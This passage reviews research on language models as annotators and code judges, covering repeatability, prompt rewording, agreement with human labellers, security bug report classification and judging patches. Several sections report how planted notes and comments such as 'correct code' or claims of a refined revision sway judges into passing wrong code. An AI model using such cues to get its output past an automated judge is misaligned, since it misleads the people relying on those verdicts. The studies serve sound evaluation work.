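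Zhao and colleagues measured repeatability at a temperature of 0.6 on 5,352 pairs from CodeJudgeBench, a collection of right and wrong answers to three kinds of task: writing code, repairing code and predicting the correct output for a test. A GPT model, whose version they do not name, gave the same verdict twice on 92.6% of the repair pairs, 85.1% of the code-writing pairs and 69.9% of the test pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so on only 50.4% of the test pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

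When a judge compares two candidates, the next test is to swap their order. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen two different programs, so its verdict depends on the order. One safe policy is to keep a verdict only if the same program wins in both orders, and to treat the rest as ties or send them to a person. On the code-writing pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right 61.0% of the time when the correct program came first and 44.3% when it came second. Qwen3-4B did better when the correct program came second (75.4%) than when it came first (67.5%), so each judge needs its own test. Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT model only with the correct answer first, to save money, so we don't know whether it favours one position.

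### Rewording the instructions

A model can answer the same prompt consistently but change its answers when the prompt is reworded. Subasic and colleagues took judging prompts from earlier work and had a model write four paraphrases of each. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" Human reviewers largely agreed that the versions called for the same judgement. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, the average kappa was 0.40 between the wordings, compared with 0.89 for identical prompts. Ten people who worked from the same paraphrases had a kappa of 0.80.

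Wording mattered less when the criteria were concrete. Kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence provided, but 0.26 for the overall quality of a chat reply. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), which studied social-science labels, also found that labels were most sensitive in categories that require interpretation. None of these tasks involved code, but "is this summary concise?" seems likely to be more sensitive to wording than "does this commit change only test files?"

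Even small edits to the instructions are worth testing. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which labels business texts, replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only about three percentage points, but restructuring the clauses gave results that differed from those of the other versions by 8 to 28 points.

Subasic and colleagues found no type of wording that was consistently best, so searching for one is unlikely to solve the problem. Combining the answers from several wordings made the results more stable but cost up to five times as much as a single prompt. Their cheaper method kept 86% of the benefit at about twice the cost of a single prompt. A labelling project can run three or four wordings on its pilot sample and read the items whose labels change. If those items cluster around one category, its definition probably needs work.

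### Adding irrelevant cues

The last test adds information that should make no difference. Zhao and colleagues tried twelve cues, which were the order of the candidates and eleven short notes in the prompt meant to favour the first candidate. One note described the first candidate as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the other as "the original, unrefined draft". The code stayed the same. The table shows how often two of the judges chose the correct program on the code-writing pairs.

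| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct one first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct one second | Qwen3-4B, correct one first | Qwen3-4B, correct one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
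| Extended, detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 54.7% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 79.8% |

The first three notes made both judges choose the first program more often, which raised accuracy when that program was correct and lowered it when it was not. The notes about length and trivia had the opposite effect, apparently because the judges treated those features as faults. Averaged over the two positions, accuracy changed by less than three points in every row, so the notes mostly affected which program the judges preferred, not how well they recognised correct code.

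Notes also changed the GPT model's accuracy. Without a note, it was right on 77.46% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell to 62.51% when a note attributed the correct answer to a well-known model, AlphaCode2, and to 60.96% when a note mentioned rich formatting and trivia. The paper's introduction attributes the 62.51% to the distracting trivia, but its detailed results do not. On the repair pairs, the "refined revision" note raised accuracy from 82.9% to 92.5%. The correct answer always came first, so this rise may only reflect a stronger bias towards the first answer.

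Cues can also sit inside the code. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 human-written programs in five languages, half of them correct, and asked models whether each one was correct. They then made six kinds of change that leave a program's behaviour alone, and every judge they tested was affected:

- **A comment that misdescribes the task.** GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs without the comment and 59.8% with it.
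- **The comment "correct code".** Llama 3.1 70B accepted 83.3% of the correct Python programs instead of 49.0%, but it rejected only 58.1% of the incorrect ones instead of 83.5%.
- **Unused functions.** One had no consistent effect. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of the correct Python programs instead of 79.7%, and rejected 46.7% of the incorrect ones instead of 63.5%.
- **Random variable names.** These usually made judges more likely to accept a program, right or wrong.
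- **A comment implying that an expert wrote the code.** The effect was small and varied between models.
- **A comment implying that a beginner wrote it.** This nearly always made judges more likely to reject the program.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the three in *Bias in the Loop* are very small, so the effects may differ in size on current models. The cues are best treated as things to test for, and the most useful to test are those that occur in the project's own data, such as a bot's name on a patch, a comment claiming that a function is safe, or the "feat:" at the start of a commit message. To test a cue, a team can add or remove it on about a hundred items and count the labels that change in each direction. If the cue changes labels and carries no real information, software can remove it before labelling. Removing a cue that does carry information, such as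 a warning from a static analyser, would discard evidence.

### Why a repeatable label can still be wrong

A model that relies on the prefix will label the InfluxDB commit a feature every time. Lowering the temperature would only reinforce this, because the model would almost always return its most probable answer, right or wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop*, some cues made verdicts more repeatable without making them more accurate. On the test pairs, the note about a confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeatability from 50.4% to 80.6%, while its accuracy, averaged over both positions, stayed at 50%. The note about formatting and trivia raised the GPT model's repeatability from 69.9% to 81.6% but lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points. Poor repeatability is therefore a reason to distrust a label, but good repeatability is only weak evidence that the label is correct.

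The probability a model assigns to its answer can mislead for the same reason. On one hard pair, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the correct program a probability of 0.012, and adding the note about its confident tone raised that to 0.707. A rule that accepts only high-probability labels could therefore accept labels whose probability a cue has inflated.

### What reasoning before the answer repairs

Letting a model reason before it answers often helps with difficult comparisons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on general judging tasks with and without reasoning. For the 4B model, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, and the share that stayed the same when the worse answer was padded rose from 73.9% to 83.5%.

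A model cannot reason its way to a rule that the instructions leave out. On safety questions, where the right verdict depends on a policy, the 4B model scored 95.3% with a written list of criteria and 87.7% with reasoning but no list. Whether a speed-up counts as refactoring also depends on a rule, so reasoning about the code cannot settle it. In the commit study, all three models were less accurate when asked to reason step by step than when given examples.

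Reasoning does not remove the effect of cues either. The judges in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* reasoned step by step, and cues still affected their verdicts. When Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging, the cues affected its verdicts less, but its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

A cue in the prompt can also change the model's explanation. In one pair from *Bias in the Loop*, the correct program checked only the 1,000 most promising candidates, while the other checked them all and was slow. Qwen3-4B initially chose the slow program on the grounds that the shortcut might miss the answer. When the prompt included a note that the first program came with detailed reasoning, the model chose the program with the shortcut, and its explanation described the shortcut as correct and efficient. Both explanations sound reasonable, so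 reading them would not have revealed which verdict was right, but running both programs on the task's tests would have.

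## Labelling requirements, reviews, issues and comments

No test can settle whether an app review expresses anger or a comment hints at a possible attack, so the standard for models is again how closely people agree with each other. In recent studies, the kappa between models and people was mostly 0.55 to 0.8. For a yes-or-no label with both answers equally common, that means they agreed on roughly 78% to 90% of items. A few results were far worse, for reasons that a project can look for in its own data.

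### How closely models match people

In *What About Emotions?*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,112 sentences from app reviews into eight emotions, including joy, trust and fear, plus labels for neutral and unreadable text. Three people labelled each sentence, using a ten-page guide revised over several rounds. GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same guide. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69, and the models agreed with them at 0.56 to 0.62. One person took about seven hours to read the guide and label the whole set, at a cost of €276. GPT-4o, the most expensive of the models, took about half an hour and cost €2.49.

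A yes-or-no question about reviews gave similar results. In *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements*, Wellhausen, Reinhardt and Schneider (2026) had two people and GPT-4.1 decide whether each of 300 reviews contained anything about usability. The two people agreed with each other at kappas of 0.76 for a driving app, 0.70 for a supermarket app and 0.61 for a music app. The paper reports kappas of 0.34, 0.55 and 0.63 for the model, but 0.34 looks like a mistake, because the paper's other results imply that the model matched the people's final labels on 79 of the 100 driving-app reviews, which is a kappa of about 0.57.

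Across all three apps, GPT-4.1 labelled 239 reviews correctly. It flagged 173 reviews, while the human labellers flagged 148. Its mistakes were not significantly associated with disagreement among the human labellers, so rereading only the disputed reviews would have missed many of the mistakes.

Shah, Hussein and colleagues tested models on topic labels for software requirements in *From Inductive to Deductive*, with labels such as "Loan" for a library system or "Sensor" for a smart home. Two analysts spent 74 hours on the labelling, including meetings, and agreed at 0.80 on one system and 0.78 on the other. GPT-4's kappa with their agreed labels was 0.54 without examples in the prompt and 0.73 to 0.74 with a few. Two much smaller models, Llama 2 and Mistral, did almost as well. Long prompts that described the system and the purpose of the labels gave kappas above 0.70 for all three models,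 compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for short prompts.

The low score without examples probably overstates the model's errors, because that prompt asked for a one-word label without listing the categories. A model that answered "Borrowing" where the analysts had written "Loan" would presumably have been marked wrong.

Two studies from November 2026 show how much agreement between human labellers can vary. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, two people sorted research papers by problem area, and their agreement score was only 0.62. The model's agreement scores with them were 0.80 and 0.64, both higher than the score between the two people.

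By contrast, people agreed almost perfectly on whether job adverts ask for collaboration or communication skills. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) collected 500 adverts for software engineers and 500 for machine-learning roles. On the software adverts, two people agreed with each other at 0.97 to 0.98, and the models agreed with them at 0.70 to 0.72. The models did better on the machine-learning adverts, at 0.75 to 0.81, but the software adverts are the fairer test because the researchers had used the machine-learning adverts to choose the models and refine the prompts.

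The weakest results are for comments about security. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) had four models label comments in which participants explained whether a piece of code was vulnerable. The models' average kappas ranged from 0.26 to 0.61.

| Study | What the labels record | Human-human kappa | Model-human kappa |
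|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | Problem area of a research paper | 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* | Research posture of a paper | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Shah and colleagues | Topic of a requirement, with examples | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Azamnouri and colleagues | Skills in software job adverts | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Motger and colleagues | Emotions in app reviews | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
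| Wellhausen and colleagues | Usability in app reviews | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.55 to 0.63 (one value corrected) |
| Camporese and colleagues | Security remarks in comments | 0.97 | 0.26 to 0.61 |

The human agreement figures were measured in different ways. The 0.97 for security remarks measures agreement between each person and a reviewer who had seen that person's labels, which makes agreement much easier. The people who labelled the usability reviews had compared their answers and revised their guidelines before the round that produced the reported kappas. In the job-advert study, people rechecked some of their labels after reading the model's evidence, which may have raised the model's score. The comparison on research papers is the cleanest, because neither person saw the other's labels or the model's, and there the model did about as well as a person.

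### Stated and implied meaning

Models do best when the information being labelled is explicit in the text, but simpler tools often do well in those cases too. Azamnouri and colleagues searched the machine-learning job adverts for phrases such as "communication skills". Of the adverts the search found, 99% did ask for communication skills, but it missed 99 of the 361 that asked for them. The missed adverts expressed the requirement indirectly, for instance by asking candidates to explain solutions to stakeholders. A project that needs only the explicit cases may not need a language model.

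Looking for implied meaning also introduces errors. In early runs, the models treated teamwork as evidence of communication skills and sometimes cited phrases that did not appear in the job advert. The final prompt had to specify that "GPU-to-GPU communication" is not a human skill, and that "we are a small team of engineers" describes the workplace rather than a requirement for the candidate.

Issue reports are similarly hard to label because their form can differ from their purpose. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on labelled examples) to sort GitHub issues into bugs, feature requests and questions. The model was least accurate on questions. It wrongly labelled 24 issues from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, as questions, perhaps because it treated uncertainty in a technical description as a request for help.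 Someone who writes "I'm not sure why this crashes" may well be reporting a bug. A smaller baseline model also did worse on questions than on feature requests, with F1 scores of 78% and 84% respectively.

Commits pose the same problem, and the models in *CommitSuite* often mistook bug fixes for refactorings.

### Specialist vocabulary and the failure on security remarks

Models can have difficulty with specialist terms even when the terms appear only in the category names. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (Binkhonain and Alfayaz, 2025) tested five models on separating functional requirements, which describe what software does, from non-functional ones, which describe qualities such as speed. The zero-shot prompt named the two categories without defining them. The models' macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. They scored higher, from 0.68 to 0.88, when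 sorting non-functional requirements into ten types, although ten categories are normally harder than two.

This is probably because "security", "legal" and "usability" mean roughly what they mean in everyday English, while "functional" has a technical meaning that even specialists apply differently. Five labelled examples raised four of the models to between 0.86 and 0.92 on the functional question. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which fell from 0.67 to 0.61.

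The study of security remarks used specialised comments and categories. The 263 comments came from master's students in computer science, who had looked for vulnerabilities in short pieces of code and explained their decisions. Four people each labelled a quarter of the comments and reviewed someone else's quarter. They answered nine yes-or-no questions about each comment, such as whether it named a variable or mentioned a possible way to attack the code. The data had not been published, so the models could not have seen the labels in training.

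Camporese and colleagues then replaced one person at a time with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-Max. The models had advantages over the person they replaced. Their prompt in the final version of the test included definitions, examples, the other people's labels and explanations of near misses, and the researchers scored the models only on comments where the original labeller and the reviewer had agreed.

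Average accuracy was 74% for GPT-5 and Claude, 83% for DeepSeek and 86% for Qwen. These figures are inflated because most of the labels apply to only a minority of comments. Average kappa was 0.26 for GPT-5, 0.30 for Claude, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.61 for Qwen. The next table shows the models' kappa for each question. People and their reviewers had agreed at 0.93 or more on every question.

| What the comment does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
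|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a variable or method | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mentions a line of code | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Uses relevant keywords | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Relates to the specific vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Relates to security | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Mentions a possible exploit | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Reports finding no vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
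| Expresses doubt | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Gives an unclear answer | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Many of the models' errors came from labelling comments based on single words. GPT-5 treated every use of "vulnerable" as a relevant keyword. Qwen made errors with "debug", which was a variable name in some comments and ordinary jargon in others. When one student wrote that no other lines seemed vulnerable, DeepSeek correctly labelled the comment as finding no vulnerability, but also labelled it as describing one. GPT-5 and Claude sometimes labelled "it is likely that" as an expression of doubt, while the human labellers did not. With one of the earlier prompts, GPT-5 labelled every comment as naming a variable or method.

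The category definitions were part of the problem. One category depends on whether the comment mentions a line number, yet the example given for "yes" begins "In this line" and contains no number. Another depends on "relevant keywords" that are not listed. The human labellers had worked out what such labels meant by discussing comments together, and the written definitions included only part of this understanding. This may be why the models did poorly even at identifying mentions of a line of code, which sounds like the easiest task.

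More detailed prompts helped little. Average kappa across the models was 0.37 when the prompt gave only the names of the labels and 0.42 when it included definitions and an example for each. It fell to 0.35 when the researchers added the other people's labels, and returned to 0.42 with the explanations of near misses. Even the gain from adding definitions was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

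The task format may also have made the labels worse. The models worked through a chat interface and had to fill in a spreadsheet with nine answers for each of dozens of comments. The researchers had already excluded several other models for returning the wrong number of rows or malformed files. Giving a model one comment at a time might produce better labels, and so might using a newer model, since all four date from 2025. The study cannot separate these effects from the difficulty of the questions.

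The models' failure was also less uniform than a comparison with the human figure of 0.97 suggests. Qwen's 0.61 is similar to the results for emotions and usability in app reviews, where independent labellers agreed at about 0.7. GPT-5 and Claude scored far lower.

### Frequent and rare categories

An average score can also be much higher than the scores for rare categories. In the emotion study, the models' F1 scores were 71% for joy, 78% for sadness and 84% for anticipation, which each had at least 182 sentences. The four rarest emotions had 24 to 54 sentences each, and the models scored 45% for anger, 42% for disgust, 36% for fear and 29% for surprise. Individual people scored 69% to 76% on those four, but their votes had helped decide the reference labels.

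The models overused the anger label, which was correct for only 35% of the sentences they gave it to. The guide reserved it for insults, hate speech and extremely negative language, so an ordinary complaint did not qualify. The models found only 22% of the sentences that expressed surprise. People also agreed least on surprise, anger and disgust, so rarity is not the only explanation for these mistakes. But when a category is rare, researchers have few examples from which to notice and correct them.

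Rarity affects precision more directly. Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20,970 bug reports from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Only 437 of them, about 2%, concerned security. Gemini found 91% of these but also flagged 19% of the others. That is roughly 400 correct flags and 3,900 false alarms, a precision of only 9%. With the same error rates, a trial on a balanced sample, where half the reports concerned security, would have given a precision of about 83%.

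GPT-4.1 flagged fewer reports as security problems, but its precision was no higher. It found 32% of the security reports, and only 8% of the reports it flagged were security reports. The prompt may have caused some of the false positives, because it listed null pointers as an example of a security problem. A null pointer is a reference to nothing, and using one often causes a crash that no attacker could exploit.

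Gemini's labels could still serve as a first filter. Someone reading only the reports it flagged would read about a fifth of the total and find nine out of ten of the security reports. But counting security bugs from these labels would overstate their number about tenfold.

### When a small trained model still wins

A much smaller model can do better when it is fine-tuned on enough human labels. Soltaniani and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, which has about 82 million parameters, on the older half of the Chromium reports. On the newer half, the model found 79% of the security reports with a precision of 84%.

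The advantage mostly disappeared on four smaller projects, each with 500 training reports, of which 24 to 82 concerned security. DistilBERT, the best of the small models on average, found 19% to 39% of the security reports there, while Gemini found 63% to 78%. But Gemini also raised many more false alarms. Its F1 score was higher than DistilBERT's on one project, about the same on another, slightly lower on a third and clearly lower on the fourth.

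A trained model also has an advantage when the aim is to reproduce a project's own habits. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) compared ways of sorting bug reports from Eclipse, a programming tool, into four levels of severity. Two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached a macro-F1 of 0.31 and 0.32 from a zero-shot prompt. Simple classifiers that count words and phrases scored 0.43 to 0.49 after training on 12,800 reports. CodeBERT, a small language model trained on 16,000 reports, reached 0.52. Llama 3, one of the larger models, scored 0.53 after fine-tuning on the same 16,000 reports. That was statistically indistinguishable from CodeBERT's score, but Llama 3 took about 27 times as long per report.

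These scores measure how well a classifier predicts the severity recorded in the database, which may not be the right one. Kanatov and colleagues cite earlier work that found different severities on about half of the duplicate reports it examined, even though duplicates describe the same problem. A classifier trained on past reports can learn how a project tends to use "major" and "minor", but a zero-shot prompt that defines "critical" as a crash, data loss or a security vulnerability cannot convey those habits. Matching the old labels may be the wrong goal for someone who wants consistent severities.

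In the requirements study, BERT, an older and much smaller language model, did far worse than DeepSeek-V3 when labels were scarce. On the ten types of non-functional requirement, BERT scored 0.31 after training on about 295 examples, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.88 without any. BERT had more training examples per category on the two yes-or-no tasks, and the gap was smaller. BERT scored 0.87 and DeepSeek-V3 0.92 for functional requirements, and BERT scored 0.80 and DeepSeek-V3 0.87 for security requirements.

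Those narrow leads are weak evidence that the prompted models are better. Binkhonain and Alfayaz tried 80 combinations of model and prompt on each task and chose the best using the same test items on which they compared it with BERT, which favours the prompted models. The test sets were also small, with about 63 and 51 items, so a few different answers could have reversed the ranking. The gap on the ten types is too large to explain that way, even with only about 37 test items.

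The number of training examples in the rarer categories seems to matter more than the size of the whole dataset. Across the security-report and requirements tasks, the small models did well with roughly 150 or more examples of the rarer category and poorly with 82 or fewer, though this is only a rough guide from eight tasks. At Chromium's rate of security reports, finding 150 would mean reading about 7,200 randomly chosen reports. Reading only those that Gemini flagged would cut this to about 1,600, but the training set would then lack any kind of security bug that Gemini does not flag.

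## Judging whether code is correct and well described

A judge can score one item by itself, choose the better of two, or compare an item with a known solution. All three are harder for code than for most text, because a tiny difference can matter a great deal and a large one may not matter at all. For example, changing `<` to `<=` can make a loop run one time too many and crash the program.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, describe two patches that changed how Django prints the last two digits of a year. One called `format(year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters, while the other took the remainder after dividing the year by 100. A judge concluded that both gave the same output, which would be true with Python's built-in `format`. But that Django file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

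The opposite mistake is to reject a correct program because it looks unfamiliar. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for the plotting library Matplotlib that fixed a colour setting in one line, where the project's developers had introduced a helper variable. The patch passed the tests, but a judge trained to assess patches scored it 0.035 out of 1.

### Scoring translations, functions and summaries

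Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, had code-writing models translate programs between languages, write functions and summarise code. They collected 150 answers for each task, and two people scored every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers used the Pearson correlation to measure how closely automatic scores followed the average human score. This correlation is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. They also tested older text metrics, which mostly count the words or characters an answer shares with a reference answer.

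| Task | Between the two people | Best prompted judge | Best older text metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Writing functions | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Summarising code | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The best judge was GPT-4o for translations and summaries, and DeepSeek-V2.5 for functions. The paper describes the first two results as near-human, but the comparison favours the judges, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's. A third person who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would reach about 0.89 on translations and 0.84 on functions. GPT-4o comes fairly close to that on translations, but the best judge on functions falls well short. It barely beats a metric that matches words, although unlike the metric it doesn't need a reference answer.

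The judges did badly on summaries largely because they rewarded detail. One summary described a Java method step by step, including its error logging and debug output. GPT-4o gave it 5, but the human score was 2.75 because a good summary would have needed only one sentence about filtering the entries in a directory.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found closer agreement between their best judge, GPT-4-turbo, and people's ratings of summaries. Nine people rated 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three ratings for each summary. Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-4-turbo and the median human rating was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python on whether the summary covered the content, but only 0.40 and 0.36 on conciseness. Ahmed and colleagues also found low agreement on conciseness. A model can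 therefore help to check whether a summary leaves something out, but it is much less reliable for judging whether the summary is too long.

### Passing wrong code and rejecting correct code

Crupi and colleagues measured how often judges accept broken programs, which correlations don't show. They used 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, written by developers or by the eight models that served as judges. Each judge received a task description and one candidate, but no reference solution, and the researchers compared its verdict with the test results. GPT-4-turbo did best overall, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

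*Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) reports lower error rates for a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, but no judge in the study had a kappa above 0.60 for agreement with test results.

| Judge | Study | Wrong code passed | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | Crupi and colleagues | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | Crupi and colleagues | 35% | 54% |
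| Qwen Coder 3B | *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* | 23% | 16% |

Suppose half of a set of programs are correct and a team keeps only those the judge passes. With GPT-4-turbo's error rates on Java, 59% of the programs it keeps would be correct, which is little better than the 50% it would get by keeping everything. With GPT-4.1-mini's rates, the figure would be 79%.

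Crupi and colleagues read a sample of each judge's mistakes. In 37% of the cases where judges passed wrong code, they had missed a bug, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly required. In another 32%, they lacked information about the surrounding project, and in 27% the description itself was ambiguous. When judges rejected correct code, the most common reason (33%) was that they flagged statements that were not in the code or reported something as missing when it was there.

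Lack of context doesn't explain everything, since the results were much the same on functions that used only the standard library.

The team also took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and made two new versions of each. One contained a small artificial bug. The other behaved exactly like the original but was written differently, for example with a renamed variable or a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones.

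A judge can catch nearly all of the artificial bugs and still pass half of the wrong Java methods. This is probably because a random edit often leaves code that looks broken, while a model that misinterprets a task produces code that looks fine but does the wrong thing. Artificial bugs are therefore a poor way to estimate how well a judge will do on real model output.

Newer judges can instead be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three collections of short programming exercises. Claude 4.5 generally passed no more than 6% to 7% of the buggy programs but rejected a moderate to high share of the correct ones. The models often rejected correct programs even with a minimal prompt, and the problem became severe when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. A judge this strict may suit someone who has many candidate programs and needs only a few good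 ones, but it would be a bad way to measure how often a code-writing model succeeds.

The type of score matters too. In *DevBench* (2026), a language-model judge and three experienced annotators rated code completions from 0 to 10. The judge scored too high in 31 of 50 cases where they differed. In 12 of those 31, it gave credit for unrequested code. Most of the other overrated completions looked plausible but had bugs.

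### Choosing between two programs

For *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), Jiang, Chen and colleagues compared 26 judges on the same pairs of right and wrong answers to programming-contest problems that Zhao and colleagues used. Random guessing would score 50%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 82.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 79.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason this way, scored 59.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 54.8%. Special training for judging did not make up the difference. Self-Taught-70B, which had such training, scored 56.4%, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller general reasoning model, scored 65.6%.

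Accuracy varies widely around these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 98.9% of the easy code-writing pairs and 62.2% of the hard ones. Part of that gap arises because the researchers defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair right.

Twelve judges averaged 79.5% accuracy on answers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on answers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair needs a wrong answer, which excludes problems a model always solves, so a stronger model's pairs probably come from harder problems. A judge that does well on an older model's output may do worse on a newer model's.

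Picking the best of several candidates is harder still, because one wrong comparison can lead the judge to pick a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues collected five answers to each problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct answer to every incorrect one. As the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the answers, but in only 42.5% when it had written them itself.

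The researchers also had models score each program separately from 1 to 5 and picked the program with the higher score, but about half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B got 39.5% of the pairs right and 11.4% wrong, and tied on 49.2%. Breaking the ties at random would bring its accuracy to about 64%, compared with 74.9% when it saw both programs together.

Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend the opposite, partly because they found that the best judges rarely kept their choice when the two answers were swapped. However, their figures contradict each other. Their most accurate judge was right in 65.3% of translation comparisons, counting both orders. It must then have been right in both orders, and therefore consistent, on at least 30.7% of the pairs, but they report its consistency as 21.3%. They may have counted "first" in both orders as the same choice, when it means that the judge switched programs.

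On current evidence, directly comparing two programs is the better way to find the stronger one, as long as the judge sees them in both orders, but it cannot establish whether either program works.

### Judges that explore the repository

Unlike a solution to a contest problem, a patch can have effects that depend on files it doesn't touch. Ugare and Chandra therefore let a judge search the project's files before giving its verdict. The judge could read the code and tests but not run them. It had to predict whether an AI-written patch would get the same test results as the developers' reference patch. It judged 200 randomly sampled patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and half of these patches passed the tests.

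| How the judge worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the full text of the changed files added | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free exploration of the project | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with a structured template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For comparison, a program that measured only the similarity between the two patches' text reached 73%, using the cut-off that worked best on those same 200 patches.

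Exploration alone did not improve Opus 4.5's accuracy. The template raised it from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 pairs of patches that the researchers had picked to be difficult. It required the judge to state what each patch changed, trace every relevant test through the code under each patch, and name a test whose result differed between the patches if it found one. A judge following the template discovered Django's own `format` function this way. The template took about twice as many steps as free exploration.

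The remaining errors on the 200 patches were mainly of three kinds:

- **Incomplete tracing.** The judge assumed what a function did without following it through, despite the instructions.
- **Missing library code.** When the source of an outside library was unavailable, the judge guessed its behaviour from function names.
- **Dismissed differences.** The judge noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would detect it.

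These accuracies apply only when a reference patch and the new tests are available to read. A team with working tests would usually just run them, so the method is most useful when setting up each project to run takes too much work.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues tested newer models on 776 attempts at coding tasks, half of them successful. They report AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and AUC is not directly comparable with accuracy. Without special training, GPT-5.4 reached 0.76 on Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified but only 0.60 on a second set covering several programming languages. The best model without special training on the second set was Kimi-K2.5, at 0.64.

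The team's own judge, Dockerless, scored 0.81 and 0.72. This 9-billion-parameter model writes a few questions about a patch, sends helper agents to look for answers in the project, and then gives a verdict. The exploration contributed surprisingly little. With no questions, Dockerless still scored 0.78 on the Python tasks, more than GPT-5.4, and asking more than four didn't help. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from training on patches from 3,700 issues. Those patches were labelled by running tests, so building a judge like this still requires running a good deal of code.

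### When passing tests is not enough

Nearly all of the correctness figures above treat test results as truth. Crupi and colleagues checked that assumption before they began. In the collection they used, the reference solution failed its own tests on 20 of 230 Java problems and 39 of 230 Python problems. On 26 other Java problems, an empty function or one that returned a fixed value passed the tests. They removed all of these problems, but their check could catch only the most obvious failures.

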